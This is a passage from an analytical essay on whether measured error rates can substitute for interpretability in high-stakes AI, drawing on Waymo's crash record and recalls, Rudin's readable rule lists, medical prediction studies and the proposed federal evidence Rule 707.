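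Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, goes further and argues that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, whereas being able to run a model at will is both. Shen begins with a "contract" that specifies the cases a model will handle, the tasks it must do and what counts as success. The evaluator then estimates

P(the model fulfils the contract | evidence about its behaviour)

An evaluator who has plenty of cases like those in the contract can measure performance directly. Otherwise the evaluator has to infer it from related tests, which is less certain. Shen accepts that interpretability can help when data are scarce or the contract is vague. Both problems are common in high-stakes work. For example, a court may want a model to be "fair" without having decided what that means. Shen wants people to define such goals precisely enough to test. By Shen's standard, a defendant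 who cannot run the model has no direct basis for trusting it and must depend on other people's tests.

In *Beyond Explainability*, Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025) propose a policy based on validation. They would require tests before and after release, have independent bodies evaluate high-risk systems, and consider holding developers strictly liable for failures, meaning liable even without negligence. Under strict liability, developers would pay even for errors that nobody could explain, which would give them a reason to test thoroughly.

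Their proposal is more moderate than its title suggests. They want developers to invest in explainability wherever the cost is reasonable, and they warn against using validation as an excuse for opacity. But they sort systems into "valid" and "non-valid" as if validity were a fixed property, although a system can be accurate in one hospital and inaccurate in the next. They also leave open how far anyone can assess the validity of a system that keeps changing.

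### The comparison with human experts

People cannot fully explain their own judgments either. An experienced radiologist may see at once that a scan looks wrong and find the reasons afterwards, and those reasons may not be what prompted the judgment. Shen points out that bettors trust chess experts because of their results, without following their thinking, and that doctors trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work. Defenders of validation ask why hospitals and courts should demand more from a model with a better record if they accept unexplained human judgment.

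A model is in some ways easier to test than a judge, who cannot forget a case and decide it again with one fact changed. An investigator with access to the model can give it the same file a thousand times, or change only the defendant's age and compare the scores.

But people can answer questions about their decisions, and a colleague can point out something they missed. Different people also make different mistakes. If two radiologists each miss 10% of tumours and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 1%. In practice the figure is higher, because some tumours are hard for everyone to see. Two copies of a model that misses 10% of tumours will miss the same ones, so a second reading by the same model adds nothing. A hospital can avoid this by pairing the model with a radiologist or a different model, provided it checks how often both make the same mistake.

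The comparison also requires measuring how well the human experts perform. Without that, a hospital can't tell whether a model that misses 10% of tumours is better or worse than its own staff.

### An average and a single case

Rudin objects to black boxes in high-stakes decisions because users can't tell how to combine the output with other information they have. A judge often knows something relevant that may not be in the model's data. Suppose a defendant's estimated risk of rearrest is 20%, and the judge learns that he has just entered a treatment programme that halves the risk. The judge should lower the estimate to about 10% if the model doesn't already account for the programme, but leave it at 20% if it does, because halving it would count the programme twice. If the model is readable, the judge can check whether it accounts for the programme.

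A vendor could partly meet this objection by publishing a list of the model's inputs, even if the model's calculation stayed unreadable. The list would show whether treatment was an input, but not whether the model had inferred it from another input, such as an address at a clinic.

Critics also object that an average error rate may not apply to a particular person, because a good average can hide a higher error rate in a small group to which that person may belong. A hospital can measure a scan-reading tool's error rate for patients with metal implants, then for older patients with implants, but it will soon have too few patients in each group to measure the rate reliably.

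Readable models also estimate risk as an average over a group. Everyone who scores 6 on a scorecard, for example, gets the same estimate. But a readable model lets people discover that the average does not fit a particular person, for instance because one of his points comes from someone else's record.

A rare error can also be so serious that a low average error rate seems irrelevant. For example, a face-recognition system might almost always identify the right suspect but once lead police to arrest an innocent person. Some philosophers would then stop calling the system reliable. A reliabilist can reply, as Durán and Formanek note, that Goldman never demanded infallibility. The belief that the system had found the right man could therefore be justified even though it was false.

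Even so, a belief can be justified without being strong enough to act on. Let p be the chance that a match is correct, B the benefit of acting on a correct match and H the harm of acting on a wrong one. Acting is worthwhile on average only if pB is greater than (1 − p)H, which means

p > H / (H + B)

If a wrongful arrest is 99 times as bad as a correct arrest is good, police should not arrest anyone on a match alone unless the match is more than 99% likely to be correct. If they only use the match to decide whose alibi to check, a wrong match does much less harm relative to the benefit of a correct one, and a less accurate system may be good enough. This calculation doesn't address whether the person arrested is owed a reason.

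### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving taxi company, offers one of the largest tests of how far validation can go. Its cars, which use deep networks among other software, had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to the company. Waymo compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with an estimate of how many human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026).

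| Type of crash | Reduction | Fewer crashes | Waymo, approx. | Human drivers, approx. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% | 841 | 185 | 1,026 |
| Airbag deployed | 82% | 357 | 78 | 435 |
| Serious injury or death | 95% | 55 | 3 | 58 |

The last row is based on only about three crashes. Allowing for chance in that number alone, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 99%. Waymo (2026) had reported the same 82% overall reduction in injury crashes for the 220 million miles to the end of March, so that result has been steady.

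These are the company's own figures, and they depend on a fair comparison. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues describe matching the human drivers to Waymo's cars by vehicle type, road type and location. An outside study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), also found a large advantage, with Waymo's driverless cars having 68% fewer crashes per mile of the kind people report to the police than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo, over roughly 50 million driverless miles, and 4.06 for human drivers.

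The advantage varied by city. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) puts the institute's figures at 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, so a new city could not assume it would see the average.

This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have been in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been on the same roads. Nobody had to interpret a network to establish this. If Waymo had kept its cars off the road until researchers could explain them, and people had driven those miles instead, there would have been roughly 840 more injury crashes.

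### Eleven cars in closed lanes

In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard", according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). On 5 November, three of the cars had entered a construction closure on Route 101, and the next day another had tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. After the ban, Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

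Waymo also issued two recalls covering all 4,488 of its cars. The recall for closed lanes lists eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, and Waymo had no permanent fix yet, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The other recall concerned police directing traffic by hand. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) explains that it followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view, and that Waymo had already updated the software.

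The recalls are consistent with the crash record, because a fleet can be much safer than human drivers on average and still have a dangerous fault in an uncommon situation. None of the eleven closed-lane incidents caused a collision or an injury, so they would not have counted in the table. Even if all eleven had caused injury crashes, the reduction would have fallen only from 82% to 81%.

The record is also weaker evidence about freeways than about city streets. Waymo expanded onto freeways only in 2025, and an older version of its safety page compared its cars with human drivers on surface streets. All the cars run much the same software, so they can repeat one another's mistakes, which may be why three of them drove into the same closure.

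Waymo did not learn how to fix the fault by measuring crashes either. It had paused freeway rides in May over the same problem, reported more than a dozen incidents to the federal regulator in June, and later resumed service (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). On 6 November it updated the software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). The last three incidents happened three days later. The update may still have helped. Eight incidents in 37 days is about one every five days, so three days is too short a period to compare the rates before and after the update. The last three incidents show only that the fault was still there.

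Something similar may have happened with school buses. Claims Journal reports that federal investigators are examining whether an update in late 2025 failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations came after the update.

This does not show that Waymo needed interpretable networks. Its engineers can replay what a car's sensors recorded, and the cause might lie outside the networks, such as in outdated information about road closures. Potter reports that California wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The state is not asking for an explanation of the networks.

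That calls for more specific validation. By the rule of three, Waymo's cars would have to handle about 300 independent closures without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that they fail at fewer than 1%. The company can collect these cases safely because it is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

Outside checks may become harder to keep up as the fleet grows. Teoh and colleagues read descriptions of individual incidents to decide which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They call this method unsustainable as the number of incidents rises, and recommend better national data.

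### When validation is enough

Validation can take the place of understanding where a system handles many similar cases, people soon find out the right answers and can trust them, and conditions stay stable long enough for past results to remain relevant. Waymo's city driving suits validation well because the cars cover millions of similar miles and a crash is usually obvious at once. Validation is not enough where individual errors are intolerable, because a low error rate does not protect the person who suffers the error. It is also not enough where someone is entitled to reasons that the system cannot give.

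A tool that looks for broken bones on X-rays comes close to meeting these conditions, and one that predicts reoffending at sentencing does not.

| Condition | Finding fractures | Predicting reoffending at sentencing |
|---|---|---|
| Many similar cases | Thousands of X-rays a year in a large hospital | Far fewer, with very different histories |
| Prompt, trustworthy outcomes | Often within days, from a second reading or a further scan | After years, and rearrest is only a rough measure of reoffending |
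| Stable setting | Bones change little, and the hospital knows when it replaces a scanner | Laws, policing and support programmes may change before the outcome is known |
| Tolerable errors | A radiologist can catch many of them | A mistake may cost someone years in prison |
| No duty to give reasons | A doctor can point to the break | The defendant may ask why the sentence is so long |

The fracture tool meets the conditions only while a radiologist also reads the X-rays. If the tool clears X-rays by itself, the hospital needs random rechecks like those described earlier to find out what it misses. A tool that predicted from the same X-rays who will break a hip in the next ten years would be harder to validate, because the hospital would have to wait a decade for the outcomes and the X-rays would show no break for a doctor to confirm.

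More testing would solve only some of the sentencing tool's problems. Several counties could pool their cases to get a larger sample. But outcomes take even longer to arrive than for pretrial scores, because the two-year period for counting rearrests begins only when the prison sentence ends. If a defendant is sentenced to three years, the court will have used the tool for another five years before anyone can check the prediction. Even a perfectly measured error rate would describe how the tool had done on other people, not explain why a particular defendant got three years.

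The same court could rely on validation if it used a model to choose who gets a text reminder about an upcoming hearing. It would know within weeks who had turned up, and it could test whether reminders help by sending them to a random group. A wrong prediction would mean an unnecessary text or a missed reminder, and the court could avoid missed reminders by texting everyone.

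## Would a simpler, readable model avoid the problem?

A court that must give defendants reasons could avoid deep networks. Duke computer scientist Cynthia Rudin proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. In *Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, & Copyright*, a statement to the US Senate, she says the rule should cover at least bail, parole, home loans and many healthcare decisions. It would exempt models that are always right and those whose results people can easily check. Garrett and Rudin would also give criminal defendants a legal right to interpretable AI.

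The rule requires someone to decide how close two models must be to count as equally accurate. If a system scores 50,000 people a year, a half-point difference in percentage accuracy means 250 more errors. Someone also has to look for the interpretable model, and a vendor that profits from a black box has little reason to search hard. Rudin also suggests a weaker rule that would let developers sell a black box if they reported how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. A buyer could then see how much accuracy the black box adds, if any.

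### A rearrest rule with three conditions

Rudin's best-known example is a short list of rules for predicting whether someone will be arrested again within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
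4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Here is how it would score two invented people:

| Condition | Man of 19, no prior offences | Woman of 34, three prior offences |
|---|---|---|
| Male and aged 18 to 20 | Yes: predict arrest | No |
| Aged 21 to 23, two or three priors | Not needed | No |
| More than three priors | Not needed | No |
| Result | Arrest | No arrest |

The man can see that the rule flags him solely because of his age and sex, and his lawyer can object to that. The woman can see that one more offence on her record would change her result. If a clerk added someone else's offence to her file, she would have only three facts to check, whereas Glenn Rodríguez had to compare his long COMPAS form with other prisoners' forms.

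Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, describe the program that produced the list. It looks for the list with the lowest value of

share of training cases the list gets wrong + λ × number of rules

where λ sets the price of each extra rule. They used a λ of 0.005, so a rule had to prevent errors in at least 0.5% of the training cases, or about 31 people, to earn its place. The program also proves that no other list built from the same candidate conditions would have a lower total. If the best list does badly, the developer knows that searching longer for a list of that kind won't help.

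The data covered 6,907 people in Broward County, Florida, 46% of whom faced a new charge within two years. The researchers split the records into ten parts, learned a list from each set of nine parts, and tested it on the remaining part. The ten lists were nearly identical, differing mainly in their age bands, and were right 66.5% of the time on average. COMPAS was right 66.0% of the time if a medium or high score counts as predicting arrest. Predicting "no arrest" for everyone would have been right 54% of the time. The gap between the lists and COMPAS was much smaller than the variation in accuracy from one test set to another.

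This is good evidence that COMPAS's secrecy and long questionnaire did not make it more accurate in Broward County. It is weaker evidence about deep networks, because neither COMPAS nor any of the eight other methods in the comparison was one. Even a readable model may be too inaccurate for deciding who goes to jail if it is wrong about a third of the people it scores, and Angelino and colleagues do not recommend using their lists.

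Both the lists and COMPAS wrongly flagged black defendants more often than white ones. A possible reason is visible in the lists, which count prior offences. Black defendants in the data had an average of 4.4 crimes on record, compared with 2.6 for white defendants. A readable rule can still be unfair, but people can argue about a specific condition in it.

### Why so many models tie

Simple models can match complex ones when nobody can predict the outcome well. Whether a man is rearrested depends partly on things that no file contains, such as whether he finds a job next month. Statisticians call this unpredictable part of the outcome "noise".

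Suppose the best possible model predicts the more likely outcome for each of 1,000 people. A cruder model makes the same prediction for 900 of them and predicts the less likely outcome for the other 100.

| How often the likelier outcome happens | Errors, best model | Errors, cruder model |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0 | 100 |
| 60% of the time | 400 | 420 |

With no noise, the cruder model is wrong every time it disagrees with the best model. With this much noise, the cruder model is correct for about 40 of the 100 people they disagree on and the best model for about 60, so the cruder model makes only about 20 more errors. Many more models therefore qualify when the outcome is noisy. A developer who accepts up to 50 extra errors could use a model that disagrees with the best one on about 50 people if there is no noise, or about 250 with this much noise.

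The Rashomon set is the set of models that do almost as well as the best one. In *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) prove that a large Rashomon set contains simple models under two main conditions. First, each good complex model must have a simple one close to it, as when a few age bands approximate a risk that falls smoothly with age. Second, a small change to a model must change its errors only slightly. They acknowledge that most such conditions are hard to check in practice.

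The researchers therefore looked for indirect evidence in 38 public datasets. Where the set of good models was largest, five standard methods, from simple to complex, usually performed within about five percentage points of one another. Developers can use this as a simple test. If several standard methods perform about equally well, a readable model of similar accuracy probably exists and is worth looking for. But the researchers counted a model as good if its error rate was up to five percentage points higher than the best model's, which means up to 50 extra mistakes per 1,000 people. A hospital might not accept that, although the researchers report similar results with other cut-offs.

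Noise also leads developers to choose simpler models, according to *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Flexible models tend to do worse on held-back cases when outcomes are noisier. Developers who notice this usually restrict themselves to simpler models, and a larger share of those models perform about equally well.

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) notes that equally good models can differ dramatically in their predictions for individuals. When Angelino and colleagues left sex out, their program produced a list that flags people with more than three priors, and people under 25 with two or three. This list's accuracy was again comparable to that of COMPAS, but it does not flag the 19-year-old man whom the first list flags. His result therefore depends on which list the court adopts. Because the lists are readable, the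 court can at least see that it is making this choice and give a reason for it.

### Can new deep networks beat readable models on tables?

Rudin (2025) argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that neural networks have made no progress on many noisy problems because the noise leaves no room for improvement. Most of the evidence concerns tabular data, which would fit in a spreadsheet with a meaningful label on each column.

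Recent comparisons partly support this. One of the strongest readable methods is the explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate curve for each input and a small chart for some pairs of inputs:

score = f₁(age) + f₂(blood pressure) + … + f₁₂(age, blood pressure) + …

People can inspect every curve, but dozens of curves are much harder to understand than a list of three conditions. Across 40 datasets in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026), this method had the highest average AUC, 0.919, compared with 0.917 for the best complex tree-based model. Two readable models that were more compact scored 0.008 and 0.014 lower than this method. The simplest models may therefore be somewhat less accurate, even where a readable model matches the best complex ones.

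The main challenge comes from tabular foundation models, which are deep networks trained in advance on many tables. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) reports that these models often outperform older methods such as boosted trees, and treats their opacity as a central concern. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026) cites a broad benchmark on which one of them, TabPFN-2.5, substantially outperformed carefully tuned tree-based models. These results are averages over many kinds of problem, so they don't show that a deep network would predict rearrest better than a simpler model. But developers can't assume the two would perform equally well, and have to compare them on their own data.

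They may also need to try several readable methods. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 of them on 216 datasets. On problems with a yes-or-no answer, no method was consistently best, and a dataset's properties did not reliably predict which would work best. Methods designed to produce very small models took much longer to train.

### Asthma and pneumonia

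The neural network mentioned earlier, which would have rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk, comes from a 1990s project that Caruana and colleagues (2015) describe in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. The project aimed to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. The neural network was the most accurate model, with an AUC of 0.86 compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

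Other researchers on the project had trained a rule-based model on the same data, and it learned a rule that asthma lowered the risk of death. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The patients with asthma did have a lower death rate in the data, but this was because they usually received intensive care.

The team assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern. They could probably have corrected the network for asthma, but they worried that it had also learned other dangerous patterns that nobody had noticed. They judged the network too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression.

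Caruana and colleagues later returned to pneumonia data with an additive model of the kind described above. It was about as accurate as the old network, and its curves again showed asthma lowering the risk. A history of chest pain also appeared to lower it, probably for a similar reason. Doctors could see these terms and change them without retraining the model.

An auditor could have found the asthma pattern in the neural network by changing "asthma" from no to yes and comparing the scores, but only if they had thought to test it. The readable model showed the doctors every factor, including those they had no reason to suspect. Even so, the doctors caught the error only because they knew enough about asthma to see that the direction of the effect was wrong. They might well have accepted an equally false pattern in an unfamiliar blood test.

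Correcting the term is also harder than spotting it. The records contain few asthma patients who did not receive intensive care, so they can't show the risk without it. Doctors would have to estimate the right value for the term from other evidence. If they deleted asthma from the inputs, the model could still learn part of the same pattern from related facts in the file, such as other lung problems.

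### Images, speech and text

A single pixel means nothing by itself, so a list of rules about pixels would be unreadable and inaccurate. Image labels are also much less noisy than rearrest, since a photograph either contains a chair or does not. A complex model can therefore improve on a simple one far more in image recognition than in predicting rearrest, and Rudin agrees that deep networks dominate in vision and language.

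Sometimes people can turn raw data into a table before giving it to a model. Rudin's Senate statement describes 2HELPS2B, a points score for the risk of seizures in critically ill patients. Neurologists identify certain features in recordings of the patient's brain activity, and the score adds up the points for those features. Rudin reports that it is as accurate as any black box that could be built from the same patient data. But a specialist has to read the recording first, a task that a deep network might otherwise do.

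Prototype networks try to make the deep network itself more readable. During training, the network selects parts of training images as typical examples of each class, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. When it receives a new photograph, it compares parts of the picture with these prototypes and gives each comparison a similarity score, s. It then multiplies each score by a weight, w, and adds them up:

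score for a class = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …

Suppose the bird's head scores 5 for similarity to that sparrow's head and its throat scores 3, and both weights are 1. The total is 8. If no other species scores higher, the network's answer is "clay-coloured sparrow". The user can see the matching parts side by side. Unlike the heat maps described earlier, these comparisons are part of the calculation that produced the answer.

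According to Rudin, such networks have been about as accurate as the black boxes they were built from, though harder to train. Rudin and colleagues conclude more broadly that interpretable networks can handle images without losing accuracy. But only the last step can be read like a scorecard. A deep network still calculates the similarity scores, and nobody can check by hand why the head scored 5 and not 2. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues showed in *This Looks Like That... Does It?* (2021) that specially designed noise, or even ordinary image compression, could lead a prototype network to make matches that no person would understand.

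A user may notice that one of these networks relies on a bad prototype, such as a ruler beside a mole, but removing it normally means slow retraining that might not work. Donnelly, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, instead calculate many equally good networks at once, so the user can reject a prototype and switch immediately to a network that doesn't use it. They tried this on a bird classifier with a planted bias and on a model for identifying skin cancer. The method guarantees performance only on the training images, so a hospital would have to test the repaired network again on new patients.

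No readable model comes close to the leading chatbots at generating open-ended text. Prototype networks, for example, can only choose among fixed classes. Rudin's rule would therefore permit a black box for open-ended text, because no readable model is equally accurate. Users of the black box would still depend on the testing and troubleshooting methods in earlier sections.

### Do people catch a readable model's mistakes?

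*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested this in experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some saw the model's formula, and others saw only its output. The formula used either two facts about the apartment or eight, but the models gave the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from what participants could see.

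People who saw the short formula were better at working out what the model would predict, which suggests that they understood it. They were no more likely to follow its advice when it was good. The researchers also included unusual apartments, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms, for which the model's price was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected these large mistakes less than people who could not. The researchers suspect that the formula overloaded participants with information, so they paid less attention to how odd the apartment was.

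The participants were members of the public with little at stake, so a judge or doctor might do better. But in the bicycle-rental study described earlier, people with business experience missed most of a readable model's worst errors.

These results don't contradict the pneumonia case, because the tasks were different. Doctors who review a model before a hospital uses it have time to check whether each curve makes medical sense. Someone who has to judge one output after another needs to notice when a case is unusual, and the formula doesn't show which cases are. Software that flagged unusual inputs might help more than displaying the formula each time.

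### A readable model with the same faults as its rivals

Reading a model also can't replace measuring its errors. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) trained ten models to identify people who had had a heart attack, using a 2022 American health survey of 442,067 people. All ten did well at first, but two of the 39 inputs, a previous diagnosis of heart disease or angina and a chest scan, partly gave away the answer because both often follow a heart attack. The table shows how four of the models performed after the researchers removed those two inputs.

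| Model | AUC, all inputs | AUC, two inputs removed |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.891 | 0.841 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.893 | 0.843 |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.893 | 0.843 |
| TabICL, a tabular foundation model | 0.893 | 0.844 |

The readable models performed as well as the deep networks both times, which supports Rudin's argument about noisy tabular data. But they also relied on the same misleading inputs and lost just as much accuracy without them. Before training any model, the researchers had identified these inputs as suspect by considering when doctors record them.

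The readable boosting machine had another fault. With a single threshold for everyone, it found 89.0% of the men who had had a heart attack but only 75.4% of the women. A complex tree-based model had almost the same gap. The curves can't show these percentages, which depend on how many men and women fall on each side of the threshold, so the researchers had to count the errors separately for each sex.

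The curves and charts helped explain the gap by showing that sex affected the score partly in combination with age, general health and smoking. Deleting the terms that involved sex therefore left a gap of about four percentage points. Editing those terms and adjusting the baseline for each sex reduced the gap to about one point. But setting separate thresholds for men and women gave practically the same result. This worked equally well on the complex model, so in this case the researchers could measure and repair the fault without a readable model.

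Bin Tareaf and colleagues then applied the 2022 models, unchanged, to 430,755 people from the 2023 survey, and the AUCs changed by at most 0.002. That is reassuring about drift over one year, but both surveys recorded only heart attacks that people had survived and knew about. A clinic that wanted to use the model to find undiagnosed heart disease would still have to test it on patients whose hearts doctors had examined, even if the staff understood every curve.

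## Do courts want an explanation or proof of a low error rate?

Before a jury hears a computer's conclusion, a judge may have to decide whether the method behind it is reliable. In American law, a party can support the method's reliability with an explanation of how it works, measurements of its error rate, or both. A federal committee's latest draft of requirements for evidence from artificial intelligence (AI) would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output. If nobody can explain the process, the judge should usually exclude the evidence, but an expert's account of the system's training, together with proof of a low error rate, can be enough to admit it. The draft is not law and may never become law.

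### The test for expert evidence

Most witnesses can testify only to what they saw or heard, but Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets experts give opinions based on specialised knowledge. The party calling the expert must show that, more likely than not, the opinion will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the case.

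In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court listed five considerations for judging a method's reliability: whether it can be tested and has been, whether other scientists have reviewed it, what its known or potential error rate is, whether standards control its use, and whether specialists generally accept it. The list is flexible, and no single factor is decisive.

None of the five Daubert factors requires an account of how the method works internally, so a deep network can do well on testing and error rate even if nobody can follow its calculation. The demand for an explanation comes mostly from the last requirement of Rule 702. A method that usually works may still be wrong in the case before the court, and an expert who does not know how it reached its result will find it hard to rule this out.

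The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, discussed two cases in which experts relied on software. In one, *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York case about a trust, an expert used Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot, to check his damages calculation. He could not remember what he had typed, name Copilot's sources or explain how it worked. The judge entered the same question several times, got a different figure each time, and found no evidence that Copilot was reliable.

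In *Jackson v. Nuvasive*, a federal patent case, the expert used two programs to score the importance of patents. The judge rejected the first because the expert couldn't explain how it calculated its score. The expert did understand the second, but the judge rejected it too because he had given all its inputs equal weight, including the number of inventors on a patent, without a reason. An explanation can therefore expose a bad method as well as support a good one. The expert doesn't seem to have offered a measured error rate, so the judge did not have to decide whether one could replace an explanation.

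### How software output avoids the test

Rule 702 applies to expert testimony, so if a party offers a program's output without an expert, the judge may have no expert opinion to assess. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee, gives the example of a witness who presents a face-recognition match but merely "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works.

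Other rules offer little protection. The hearsay rule generally bars using what someone said outside court to prove that it is true, but it covers statements by people, not programs. Rule 901, on authenticity, requires only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that an item is what the party claims. For the output of a process or system, subsection (b)(9) suggests showing that the process or system "produces an accurate result". A party can sometimes establish authenticity with a written certificate instead of a witness.

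In *United States v. Gafford* (2025), a woman whose mail had not arrived posted herself an Apple AirTag tracking device and followed its signal to the defendant's home. She did not know how the device worked, but she had tested it by posting it to her brother. An appeals court held that this was enough under Rule 901. One success proves almost nothing as a validation study, since the formula used earlier for a test with no errors gives an upper bound of 95% on the error rate. Few people would doubt an AirTag, but a court could apply the same low standard to an unfamiliar face-recognition program.

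The judge in *United States v. Gogic*, a drug-trafficking case in New York, refused to admit the prosecutors' spreadsheets of messages without further proof of accuracy. European police had taken the messages from Sky ECC, an encrypted phone service. The defence argued that someone had probably used AI to create the spreadsheets, and prosecutors had only a vaguely worded certificate to show where the files came from.

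The committee's reporter, the law professor who prepares its drafts, said that depending on authenticity rules for this was risky because they set a low standard and are not about reliability. According to *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, the reporter also warned that repealing subsection (b)(9) could have unintended consequences for evidence from simple machines.

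### Proposed Rule 707

The committee published its first solution in August 2025 and rewrote it in May 2026 after public comment.

| | August 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence covered | "Machine-generated" evidence, except from simple scientific instruments | Products of artificial intelligence |
| When the rule applies | A party offers no expert, but Rule 702 would apply if a witness gave the same opinion | The same |
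| What the party must show | The four requirements of Rule 702 | The same four, written out |
| Need for an expert | None stated in the rule | Ordinarily required, except in "exceptional circumstances" |
| Notice to the other side | None | Reasonable notice |

The new version defines AI as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. This definition doesn't mention learning or complexity, so it would probably cover the logistic regression behind COMPAS as well as a deep network.

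A draft note advises judges applying the rule to consider whether the training data represent the relevant population and whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case. It also advises them to ask whether someone can reproduce or audit the output, whether independent evaluators and the opposing party have had access, and whether that party knows enough about how and why the process works.

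If nobody can explain the process, the judge should "in most cases" find that the party has not shown that it is reliable. But the party can overcome this by having an expert describe how the system was trained and by proving that its error rate is low, for example through validation studies.

For deep networks, this exception could easily become the usual route to admission. Nobody can fully explain how a large network reaches a particular result, so without the exception courts would exclude nearly all such output. Any developer can supply an expert on training, so the outcome would depend mainly on the validation studies. This is close to the argument that validation can replace understanding, except that the party offering the evidence must produce the studies or the output will be excluded.

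The committee bases its demand for an explanation on a comparison with human experts who rely on experience and must explain how it leads to their conclusions. Usually nobody has measured how often a detective who interprets drug slang is wrong, for example, so the court has little besides his explanation. If independent testers have run a network on thousands of cases with known answers, the court has better evidence of the network's reliability than of the detective's.

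The draft note also attributes the problem to a machine that "has developed the ability to program itself". This is misleading, because people design the training procedure, choose the data and decide when to stop training. A judge who thinks of the system as self-programmed may not ask who made those choices or whether they made them well.

In November 2025, the committee's draft note described the standards as difficult and "sometimes impossible" to meet without expert testimony. The May version changed this to "ordinarily" impossible, but it still allows for convincing validation tests and objective studies showing a low error rate.

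### Which error rate?

The draft does not define a low rate of error, and the same system can have very different error rates for different tasks. Suppose a face-recognition program wrongly matches photographs of two different people once in 100,000 comparisons. If police already have a suspect and compare his photograph with a picture from the crime scene, an innocent suspect has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of being matched.

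If police have no suspect and search a database of 500,000 people, the program will on average match five of them wrongly:

500,000 × 1/100,000 = 5

If the culprit is in the database and the program finds him, he is one of about six matches. If he isn't in the database, every match is wrong. In either case, an expert could truthfully tell the court that the program makes one error in 100,000 comparisons.

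In *Gatlin v. Welle* (2025), a man sued after St. Louis police arrested and jailed him largely because of a false match. The database consisted mostly of people of colour who had received traffic tickets, so a culprit who had never had a ticket might not have been in it, however accurate the program was. Because a method must apply reliably to the facts of the case, a judge should ask for the error rate of the search police ran on that database.

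### Objections from both sides

The Justice Department cast the only vote against publishing the draft rule, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary to Get Public Feedback on Draft AI Evidence Rule* (2025). The committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments on the published version. Some commenters thought courts did not need a new rule, and the American Bar Association called it redundant, according to Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). The ACLU, a civil-liberties group, disagreed, and Furman lists it among commenters who wrote that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

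Criminal defence lawyers and business groups, often on opposite sides, both feared the rule would let in more unreliable evidence. NACDL (2026), the national association of criminal defence lawyers, objected that the text assumed parties would offer AI evidence without an expert. It cited Lawyers for Civil Justice, a coalition of corporations and the lawyers who defend them, which had called the rule a "pathway for admission". The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business group, argued that the text would probably encourage such evidence.

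Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor who advised the committee, replied that "the status quo already allows this". *Gafford* supports her claim. But a party that now calls an expert to be safe might stop if a new rule listed what it could prove instead. The May redraft addresses this by normally requiring an expert.

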